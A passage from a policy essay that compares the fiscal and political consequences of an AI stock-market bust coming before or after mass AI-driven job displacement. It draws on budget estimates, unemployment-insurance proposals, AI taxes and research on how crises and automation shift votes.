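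Interest rates have since risen above what the projection assumed. In February, CBO (2026) expected the ten-year yield to average 4.1% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, with a two-thirds chance that the 2026 average would be between 3.5% and 4.8%. The 5.02% yield is above that range, though one day's yield cannot be compared exactly with a yearly average. If the government eventually paid 0.7 percentage points more than expected on a debt of about $31 trillion, the extra interest would be roughly $220 billion a year.

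The Federal Reserve would also find large early rate cuts hard to justify, because inflation is 3.7%, nearly twice its 2% target. Rates are high enough to leave plenty of room for cuts, but on 4 December investors saw about a 95% chance that the Fed would raise its rate by a quarter of a point at its meeting on 8–9 December, and they expected two more rises in 2027. Rainey reports that hourly wages have risen by only 3%, less than inflation, so the average worker is losing purchasing power before either shock arrives.

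A bust would ease some of this pressure. Investors buy government bonds when shares fall, and Pringle lists the AI sell-off among the reasons long-term yields fell in the autumn. Weaker demand would also slow inflation. Over the summer the Treasury bought back long-term debt and paid for it with short-term debt, which James Sullivan of JPMorgan compared to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". The swap ties the government's interest bill more closely to the Fed's rate, so the bill would fall quickly if a bust led to rate cuts and rise quickly if displacement arrived during a boom that kept rates high.

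### What each shock does to the budget

The two shocks reduce different taxes. The federal government collected $3.32 trillion in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). About 67% was withheld tax, mostly taken from pay. Another 18% was other income and payroll tax, net of refunds, a category that includes tax on capital gains. Corporate income tax was a much smaller share, at 6% of receipts from October to January, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026).

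Job displacement would mainly reduce the 67% share, while a bust would first reduce the 18% share from other income and payroll taxes. That 18% is about $980 billion a year. Assuming a bust cut it by 30%, the government would lose about $290 billion in a year, before counting the effects of any recession.

Suppose AI displaces 2.6 million workers from jobs paying $100,000 each, on which the government collected $30,000 each in income and payroll taxes. Each employer spends $30,000 on the AI that replaces a worker and saves $70,000. If the firm is profitable, it pays 21% corporate tax on that saving, or $14,700. The workers receive $2,000 a month in benefits, for six months in good times and for a year after a bust, when Congress has often extended them. Suppose also that a bust has added $1.5 trillion to the national debt, about 5% of GDP, at 5% interest.

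| First-year cost ($ billion) | Displacement first | Displacement after a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax on wages | 78 | 78 |
| Extra tax on company profits | −38 | 0 |
| Unemployment benefits | 31 | 62 |
| Interest on debt from the bust | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 71 | 215 |

The same layoffs cost three times as much after a bust as before one. The table probably exaggerates the gap, because some firms would still be making profits. The $75 billion of interest would also come due eventually if the layoffs came first, but not when the displaced workers first needed help. At a yield of 2%, the interest would be $30 billion.

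A government that borrowed $409 billion in October 2026 alone could afford either total. But the example uses the smallest job loss that counts as mass displacement, and the cost would grow in proportion if ten million people lost work. Official estimates of economic risk help little here. In CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, each of four worse-than-expected scenarios adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over ten years, on top of a projected $24.4 trillion. In the example, one bad year for capital gains would cost as much as a typical one of those scenarios does over ten years.

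Displacement would also weaken programmes funded by payroll taxes. The Social Security retirement fund is due to run out in 2032, according to CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), and it could then pay benefits only from incoming revenue. Fewer people on payrolls would bring that date forward.

### Is an early correction better?

The growth of debt supports Baker's view that a crash now would do less harm than one a year later. At this year's pace of borrowing, lenders could have hundreds of billions of dollars more at risk by then. An early correction might also leave time to prepare for job losses, and would make computing cheaper for schools, hospitals and small firms that could not afford it during the boom.

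This argument supports welcoming a correction that has already begun more strongly than it supports causing one. Jordà and colleagues cite a calculation by John Williams that the interest-rate rises needed to prevent the American housing boom of the 2000s would have slowed the economy more than the Great Recession did. They also point out that many booms never end in a crisis, so a government that stopped every boom would stop some good ones.

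Time to prepare helps only if people use it. A family that saves $500 a month needs 40 months to replace $20,000. After the dot-com crash, American payrolls did not regain their earlier level until almost five years after the Nasdaq's peak. If AI shares collapsed in 2028 and mass displacement followed in 2030, many families would still have little in savings, and the government would still be paying for the first shock. Cheap computing would help hospitals, but it would also help employers replace staff.

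A crash could also persuade people that AI was never important. A senator who had watched AI companies miss their revenue targets and fail might see no reason to spend money on workers whom AI had not yet replaced. Preparation would then stop even though the correction had allowed more time for it. Tawil notes that many people regard the next few years as a critical period for planning, and a bust is most likely to happen in those years.

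The size of the correction matters more than its timing. A fall in share prices that left unemployment below 7% would probably do displaced workers little extra harm, and it would stop the debt from growing. A deep recession two or three years before mass displacement would cost the government the most, as well as any family that had kept its job until then. Baker's argument is strongest if the alternative to a moderate bust now is a severe one later, which is plausible but can't be checked in advance.

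### Measures that help in either order

Unemployment insurance does not depend on why a job disappeared, which is useful when nobody can tell whether AI or a slump caused a layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would cover more kinds of workers and pay benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks.

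For the family in the bust-first example, the extra six months would be worth $12,000 and would save about $26,000 of the pension, because they could avoid selling shares at a low price and paying tax and penalties on the withdrawal. But the trigger suits a deep recession better than displacement. If mass displacement alone raised unemployment to 5.5%, the full 52 weeks would never begin. A trigger based on how long people had been out of work, or on job losses within an occupation, would work in either order.

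Unemployment benefits also end long before the loss of pay does. Six months of benefits at $2,000 a month would replace about 11% of the family's expected loss if the worker were displaced today, and about 4% if unemployment were above 8% at the time. This supports the argument in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) that sweeping displacement would need other policies as well.

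Wage insurance addresses the longer loss by paying part of the gap between a worker's old pay and their pay in a new job. If it covered half the gap for two years, someone who went from $100,000 to $70,000 would receive $15,000 a year. Tawil recommends testing it now, along with practical training and better data on jobs, because these steps make sense whether AI displaces workers quickly or slowly. Wage insurance works best when jobs are available, since a worker who cannot find one after a bust receives nothing from it and needs unemployment benefits instead.

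Robert Litan proposes transition insurance, which is more specific to AI, and gives its costs in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Any scheme that paid only people displaced by AI would have to identify them, which even economists with payroll records find hard.

Taxes on AI could help pay for the response to job losses. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed excise tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. NPR reports that Bill Gates also wants to tax AI and robots, partly to make it comparatively cheaper to keep employing people.

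In the government example, a 20% tax on the $30,000 that a firm spends on AI raises $6,000 for each worker replaced. After allowing for lower corporate tax, that makes up about a third of the revenue lost when a profitable firm replaces the worker. A tax of about 65% would make up all of it, and the employer would still save more than $50,000 by automating. A tax would therefore do little to protect jobs that AI can do very cheaply. It would protect jobs where automating saves little, but it would also discourage uses of AI that replace nobody.

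The order of events affects how much a tax on AI use would raise. If displacement comes first, firms are using a lot of AI and can afford to pay. After a bust, a tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less as AI got cheaper, and it would fall on suppliers already close to failure. A fixed charge per token would lose less revenue as prices fell, but it would take a growing share of each sale. Neither would raise much in the first months of a slump, so the government would still have to borrow to pay the first benefits.

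That favours passing the rules before either shock. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of displacement is not a reason to wait. Longer benefits that start automatically once a set trigger is met cost almost nothing while unemployment is 4.0%. If Congress waited until after a bust, it would be deciding how much to spend on displaced workers while revenue was falling and other groups were asking for help.

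## How does the order change the political backlash?

A government can prepare for either shock only if voters elect people who agree to do it. Economists have found that after financial crises, and in places that lost work to robots or imports, support often moved towards the far right or away from moderates. But the studies of crises are about failing banks, so they are a poor guide to a fall in AI shares that doesn't cause banks to fail.

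### Elections after financial crises

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) compared the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of banking crises. They could classify extremist parties reliably only from 1919. In the five years after a crisis, far-right parties won 4.9 percentage points more of the vote than in other years, after allowing for growth, inflation and lasting differences between countries. The uncertainty range for this estimate is about 0.3 to 9.5 points. For elections since 1950, the estimate is 3.8 points and more precise. Far-left parties made no significant gains.

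Norway is a typical case. The right-wing populist Progress Party won 3.7% of the vote in 1985 and 13% in 1989, two years after a banking crisis. The general result also holds when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis are excluded. But it depends on how the researchers label parties. They count the UK Independence Party as far right and Italy's Five Star Movement as far left, and other labels could change the contrast between the far right and the far left.

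Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect. Funke and colleagues also looked separately at recessions that were deeper than the average financial recession but involved no banking crisis. Output per person shrank by 5.8% a year in these recessions, yet they changed politics much less than banking crises did. This may be because governments rescue banks that voters blame for the trouble, but vote totals cannot show whether that is the reason.

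Funke and colleagues deliberately left stock-market crashes out of their definition of a financial crisis. By that definition, the American recession of 2001 was ordinary because no major bank failed. A recession after an AI investment bust that mainly hurt shareholders would also be ordinary. Voters might well punish whoever was in office, but this evidence gives no reason to expect a surge in support for the political extremes unless the bust also caused lenders to fail.

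Governing becomes harder after a crisis as well. The economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2014) had found that parliaments fragment after crises, and they linked the resulting deadlock to slow recoveries. Funke and colleagues confirmed the fragmentation over a longer period. They measure it as the chance that two members picked at random belong to different parties:

fragmentation = 1 − sum over parties of *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))

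Here *n* is a party's number of seats and *N* is the total. A 100-seat parliament divided 55 to 45 scores 0.50. If a new party takes 20 seats and leaves the old ones with 45 and 35, the score rises to 0.64 and no party has a majority. A government without a majority would struggle to pass a programme for displaced workers, even if most members of parliament wanted one.

Most of these effects fade. The economist Jérémie Cohen-Setton reports that the researchers found far-right votes and government majorities back near their historical averages ten years after a crisis, with only the number of parties still higher. The same researchers were less reassuring about 2008 in a later History News Network article, *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*.

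*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, by de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, found that votes for right-wing extremists depended on an economy's cumulative growth over several years, as well as its growth at the time of the election. If the same holds for an AI transition, the time between the job losses and the financial correction matters more than their order. The effects of two slumps within three years would add up whichever came first, but those of slumps in 2028 and 2036 might not.

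De Bromhead and colleagues found the largest effects in young democracies, in countries that had lost the First World War, and in countries where small parties could easily enter parliament. The United States fits none of these descriptions, and a new extremist party would find it hard to win seats there. But voters can also change an existing party from within, and American elections after 2000 suggest that some voters did.

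### Elections where robots or imports took jobs

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency in 2016. They scored each local labour market by how many robots its industries added nationwide per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. If a tenth of local workers make cars, and carmakers nationwide add ten robots per thousand workers, the car industry adds one point to the local score. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican vote share from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

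In a simple comparison, one extra point of exposure was associated with a Republican gain of 2.0 percentage points. Controlling for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and the state reduced this to 0.5. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.3, based on predicting exposure from each area's mix of industries in 1980, which is unlikely to reflect local troubles just before the election. A check using robot adoption in Europe gave 6.8 with the full set of controls, but its margin of error is too large for the estimate to be useful.

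The estimate of 1.3 implies that Hillary Clinton would have won by 278 electoral votes to 260 if robot exposure had grown 95% less. That result depends on Pennsylvania, which she would have won by 0.01% of the vote. With the smaller estimate of 0.5, only Michigan would have changed sides, and Trump would still have won.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) similarly calculate in *Importing Political Polarization* that halving the growth in import competition from China would have given Clinton Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Both calculations could be right, because fewer than 78,000 votes separated the candidates in those three states, a margin small enough for even a weak influence to be decisive.

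Autor and colleagues' broader evidence is more useful. They compared areas whose industries faced different amounts of new Chinese competition, counting only the import growth that came from China's growing ability to export. Between 2002 and 2010, donations from left-leaning donors grew about 35% more in a heavily exposed district than in a lightly exposed one, and donations from right-leaning donors grew about 23% more. Donations from moderates showed no clear change. By 2016, the heavily exposed district was also 13 points more likely to have elected a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. If exposure had no effect, chance would still produce an election estimate at least that far from zero nearly one time in ten, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

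Losses from import competition pushed voters in opposite directions. Counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans. In the other counties, heavy exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points. A study of presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 found that import competition hurt Republican candidates.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimates exposure in Western Europe for each person instead of each area. The estimate combines the jobs someone with that person's characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. This avoids relying on people's current jobs, which automation may already have changed. But it measures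 vulnerability, so it does not show how people vote after a machine has replaced them.

According to Bocconi University's summary of the work, support for the radical right was 3.5 points higher among people with high exposure than among those with low exposure, when average support was only about 5%. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less likely to have a permanent contract. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation.

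Piero Stanig, quoted by PsyPost, calls automation one of many causes and suspects that the decline of trade unions helps explain why the reaction went to the right. Researchers at Brookings suggest that a strong welfare state may soften the effect. If either is correct, the same job losses could have different political effects in Denmark than in Ohio.

| Shock | What the study compares | Difference in votes |
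|---|---|---|
| Banking crises, 20 countries | The five years after a crisis with other years | Far right 4.9 points higher |
| Robots, United States | Counties with high and low exposure, 2012–16 | Republicans about 0.9 points higher |
| Chinese imports, United States | Counties with high and low exposure, 2000–16 | Republicans about 1.0 point higher |
| Robots, Western Europe | People with high and low exposure | Radical right 3.5 points higher |

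The sizes are not directly comparable because the first row measures a change in whole countries, and the others miss any shift that happened everywhere at once. A vote for a Republican is also a much broader choice than a vote for a radical-right party.

These findings may not apply to AI. In the United States, robots mainly hurt men without degrees, whereas AI threatens office workers, many of them graduates in cities that vote Democratic. Autor and colleagues' results for different counties suggest that such voters might move left, if they moved at all.

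### Whom would voters blame?

After a bust, the obvious people to blame are investors, lenders and the heads of AI companies, especially if the government rescues any of them, but past crises have also turned anger on other groups. Funke and colleagues observe that the far-right parties that gain after crises often blame minorities or foreigners, as Californian campaigners blamed Chinese workers after 1873. After the 2008 crisis, Americans directed their anger at different targets. The Tea Party movement began in early 2009 with protests against government spending and help for indebted homeowners, while Occupy Wall Street attacked the banks two years later.

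Voters who lost work to machines did not reliably blame machines. In a 2014 poll that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54 gave technology replacing jobs as a reason they were not working, and 32% gave jobs going overseas. Yet in 2016 the areas with the most new robots moved towards a candidate who barely mentioned technology and promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs.

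If mass displacement came first, the companies replacing staff would probably be rich. Italo Colantone argues, in Bocconi University's summary, that imports ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and so could in principle produce money for redistribution. Companies that automate with AI would likewise have profits to tax, though they could spend some of them on lobbying against the tax. After a bust, AI companies would have less money to tax or to spend on lobbying. They could also argue that a new tax or rule would bankrupt them, which might persuade legislators whose districts have unfinished data centres.

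Displaced voters may not ask for redistribution in any case. Autor and colleagues describe a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which people who lose from globalisation come to identify with their nation more than with their class, and so want more protection from trade and less redistribution. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found evidence for the protectionist part. Members of Congress from districts hit by imports voted for protectionist bills more often, whichever party held the seat. For AI, the equivalent would be limits on what firms may automate, which would hurt AI shares more directly than a tax that paid for benefits.

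| Step in the argument | Evidence or inference? |
|---|---|
| Far-right parties gain after banking crises | Evidence from 20 countries |
| They would gain after a crash that hurts only shareholders | Inference, and the results for ordinary recessions count against it |
| Exposure to robots or imports moves votes | Evidence, though the direction varies |
| AI displacement would move office workers' votes in the same way | Inference |
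| Voters blame financiers after a bust and AI companies after layoffs | Inference, and past voters often blamed foreigners |
| Profitable firms are easier to tax | Inference from the kind of firm that adopts robots |

The evidence on timing is a little firmer. According to Autor and colleagues, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi found that polarised voting in Congress after a financial crisis was temporary. The political effects of Chinese imports lasted much longer. Most of the shock was over by 2008, but heavily exposed counties still favoured Republicans more in 2016. One explanation is that banks recover but many lost factory jobs do not return. So anger after a bust might fade before mass displacement arrived, but anger about displacement would probably last until a later bust.

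The electoral calendar could matter as much. Based on the yearly rates estimated earlier, there is about a one-in-four chance of a bust in 2028, when Americans elect a president. The campaign would be about lost savings and failed companies, and the winner would still be in office if mass displacement came by 2032. If displacement came first, in 2030 for example, candidates in the 2032 election would have to say what they would do about AI itself.

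If job losses come first, they could cause a crash through politics as well as through unpaid loans. People who had lost work might vote to limit automation or data centres, which would lead investors to expect lower profits and sell.

### Opinion in 2026

Many Americans wanted to limit automation long before anyone could buy shares in a company like Anthropic. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,135 adults, cited by Frey and colleagues, 58% said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, while 41% thought such replacement was justified. In the same year, 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous jobs.

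By 2026 politicians were more worried too. Scherer writes in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers of both parties agree that AI will transform the world, even when they criticise its effects on children or the electricity grid. In autumn 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT to judge federal job descriptions. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on building data centres. Voters backed limits on data centres in November's midterms.

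People fear AI for its effect on work, but it is facing its first electoral test over data centres. Research by Autor and colleagues on why trade became such a political issue may help explain this. The costs of trade were concentrated in particular industries and places, so people could see them. A data centre is also easy to see, because it is a large building on a known site. The jobs that young people have lost to AI so far are mostly vacancies that employers never advertised, which are harder to see and protest against.

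Telling people about automation may not change what they want from government. In the late 2010s the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments that gave American workers information about its threat to jobs. The information convinced them that the threat was real but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The workers were reading about other people's jobs, and layoffs at their own firm might affect them more. Even so, the experiments are a reason to doubt that warnings alone will build support for preparing early.

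### Would a bust make AI look like hype?

A crash could make it harder to pass laws about job losses, because it would look like proof that AI did not work. That conclusion would be wrong if shares had fallen because competition made AI cheap, since cheaper AI would put more jobs at risk. The economist Joseph Stiglitz describes the risk of such a fall in Market Realist's *Nobel-winning economist says AI will be useful* (2026).

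Legislators would be under pressure to respond to the crash itself. In July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt, the Senate voted 99 to 0 for the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts. The act did nothing for travel agents or newspaper staff, who were losing jobs to the internet. The main law after the 2008 crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, also regulated finance, but only three Republicans in each chamber voted for it. The two votes fit the research on deadlock, though two laws are too few to test it.

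An AI bust would probably have a similar effect on the agenda. Support would grow for rules on data-centre debt, on companies that fund their own customers and on what AI companies tell investors. Limits on data centres would matter less because fewer companies would be building data centres. Rules on how employers use AI, and money for workers it had not yet displaced, would be harder to defend. On the other hand, AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and legislators would worry less about holding back a booming industry. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

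Scherer thinks politicians should now stop talking about mass automation, because the bubble is the greater danger to workers. Eight technology companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500's value, and the Trump administration has removed rules that kept private funds' riskier loans out of workers' retirement accounts. Many of the loans that pay for data centres fall due within a few years, so a crash is likely even if AI transforms the economy, as long as it does so more slowly than investors expect. Scherer adds that politicians who accept the industry's story of imminent transformation end up debating policy on the industry's terms.

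The argument about loans is the strongest one here, and the odds estimated earlier also favour a bust coming first. Scherer's case against automation is much weaker. It relies partly on the claim that language models are too unreliable to replace workers, and partly on a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. Coding systems have improved a great deal since that study. Scherer also points out that AI has not measurably raised productivity across the economy, but the productivity J-curve predicts this while firms are still reorganising. Displacement has probably already begun among young workers.

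The same worker could also face both dangers, losing a job when the bubble bursts and finding, when the economy recovers, that a program is doing it. NPR calls this a "double whammy". Scherer is right that some employers use the threat of replacement to hold down pay. But a politician who spent 2027 telling voters that AI was "bullshit", the word Scherer recommends, would struggle to ask them in 2030 for money to help the people it had replaced.
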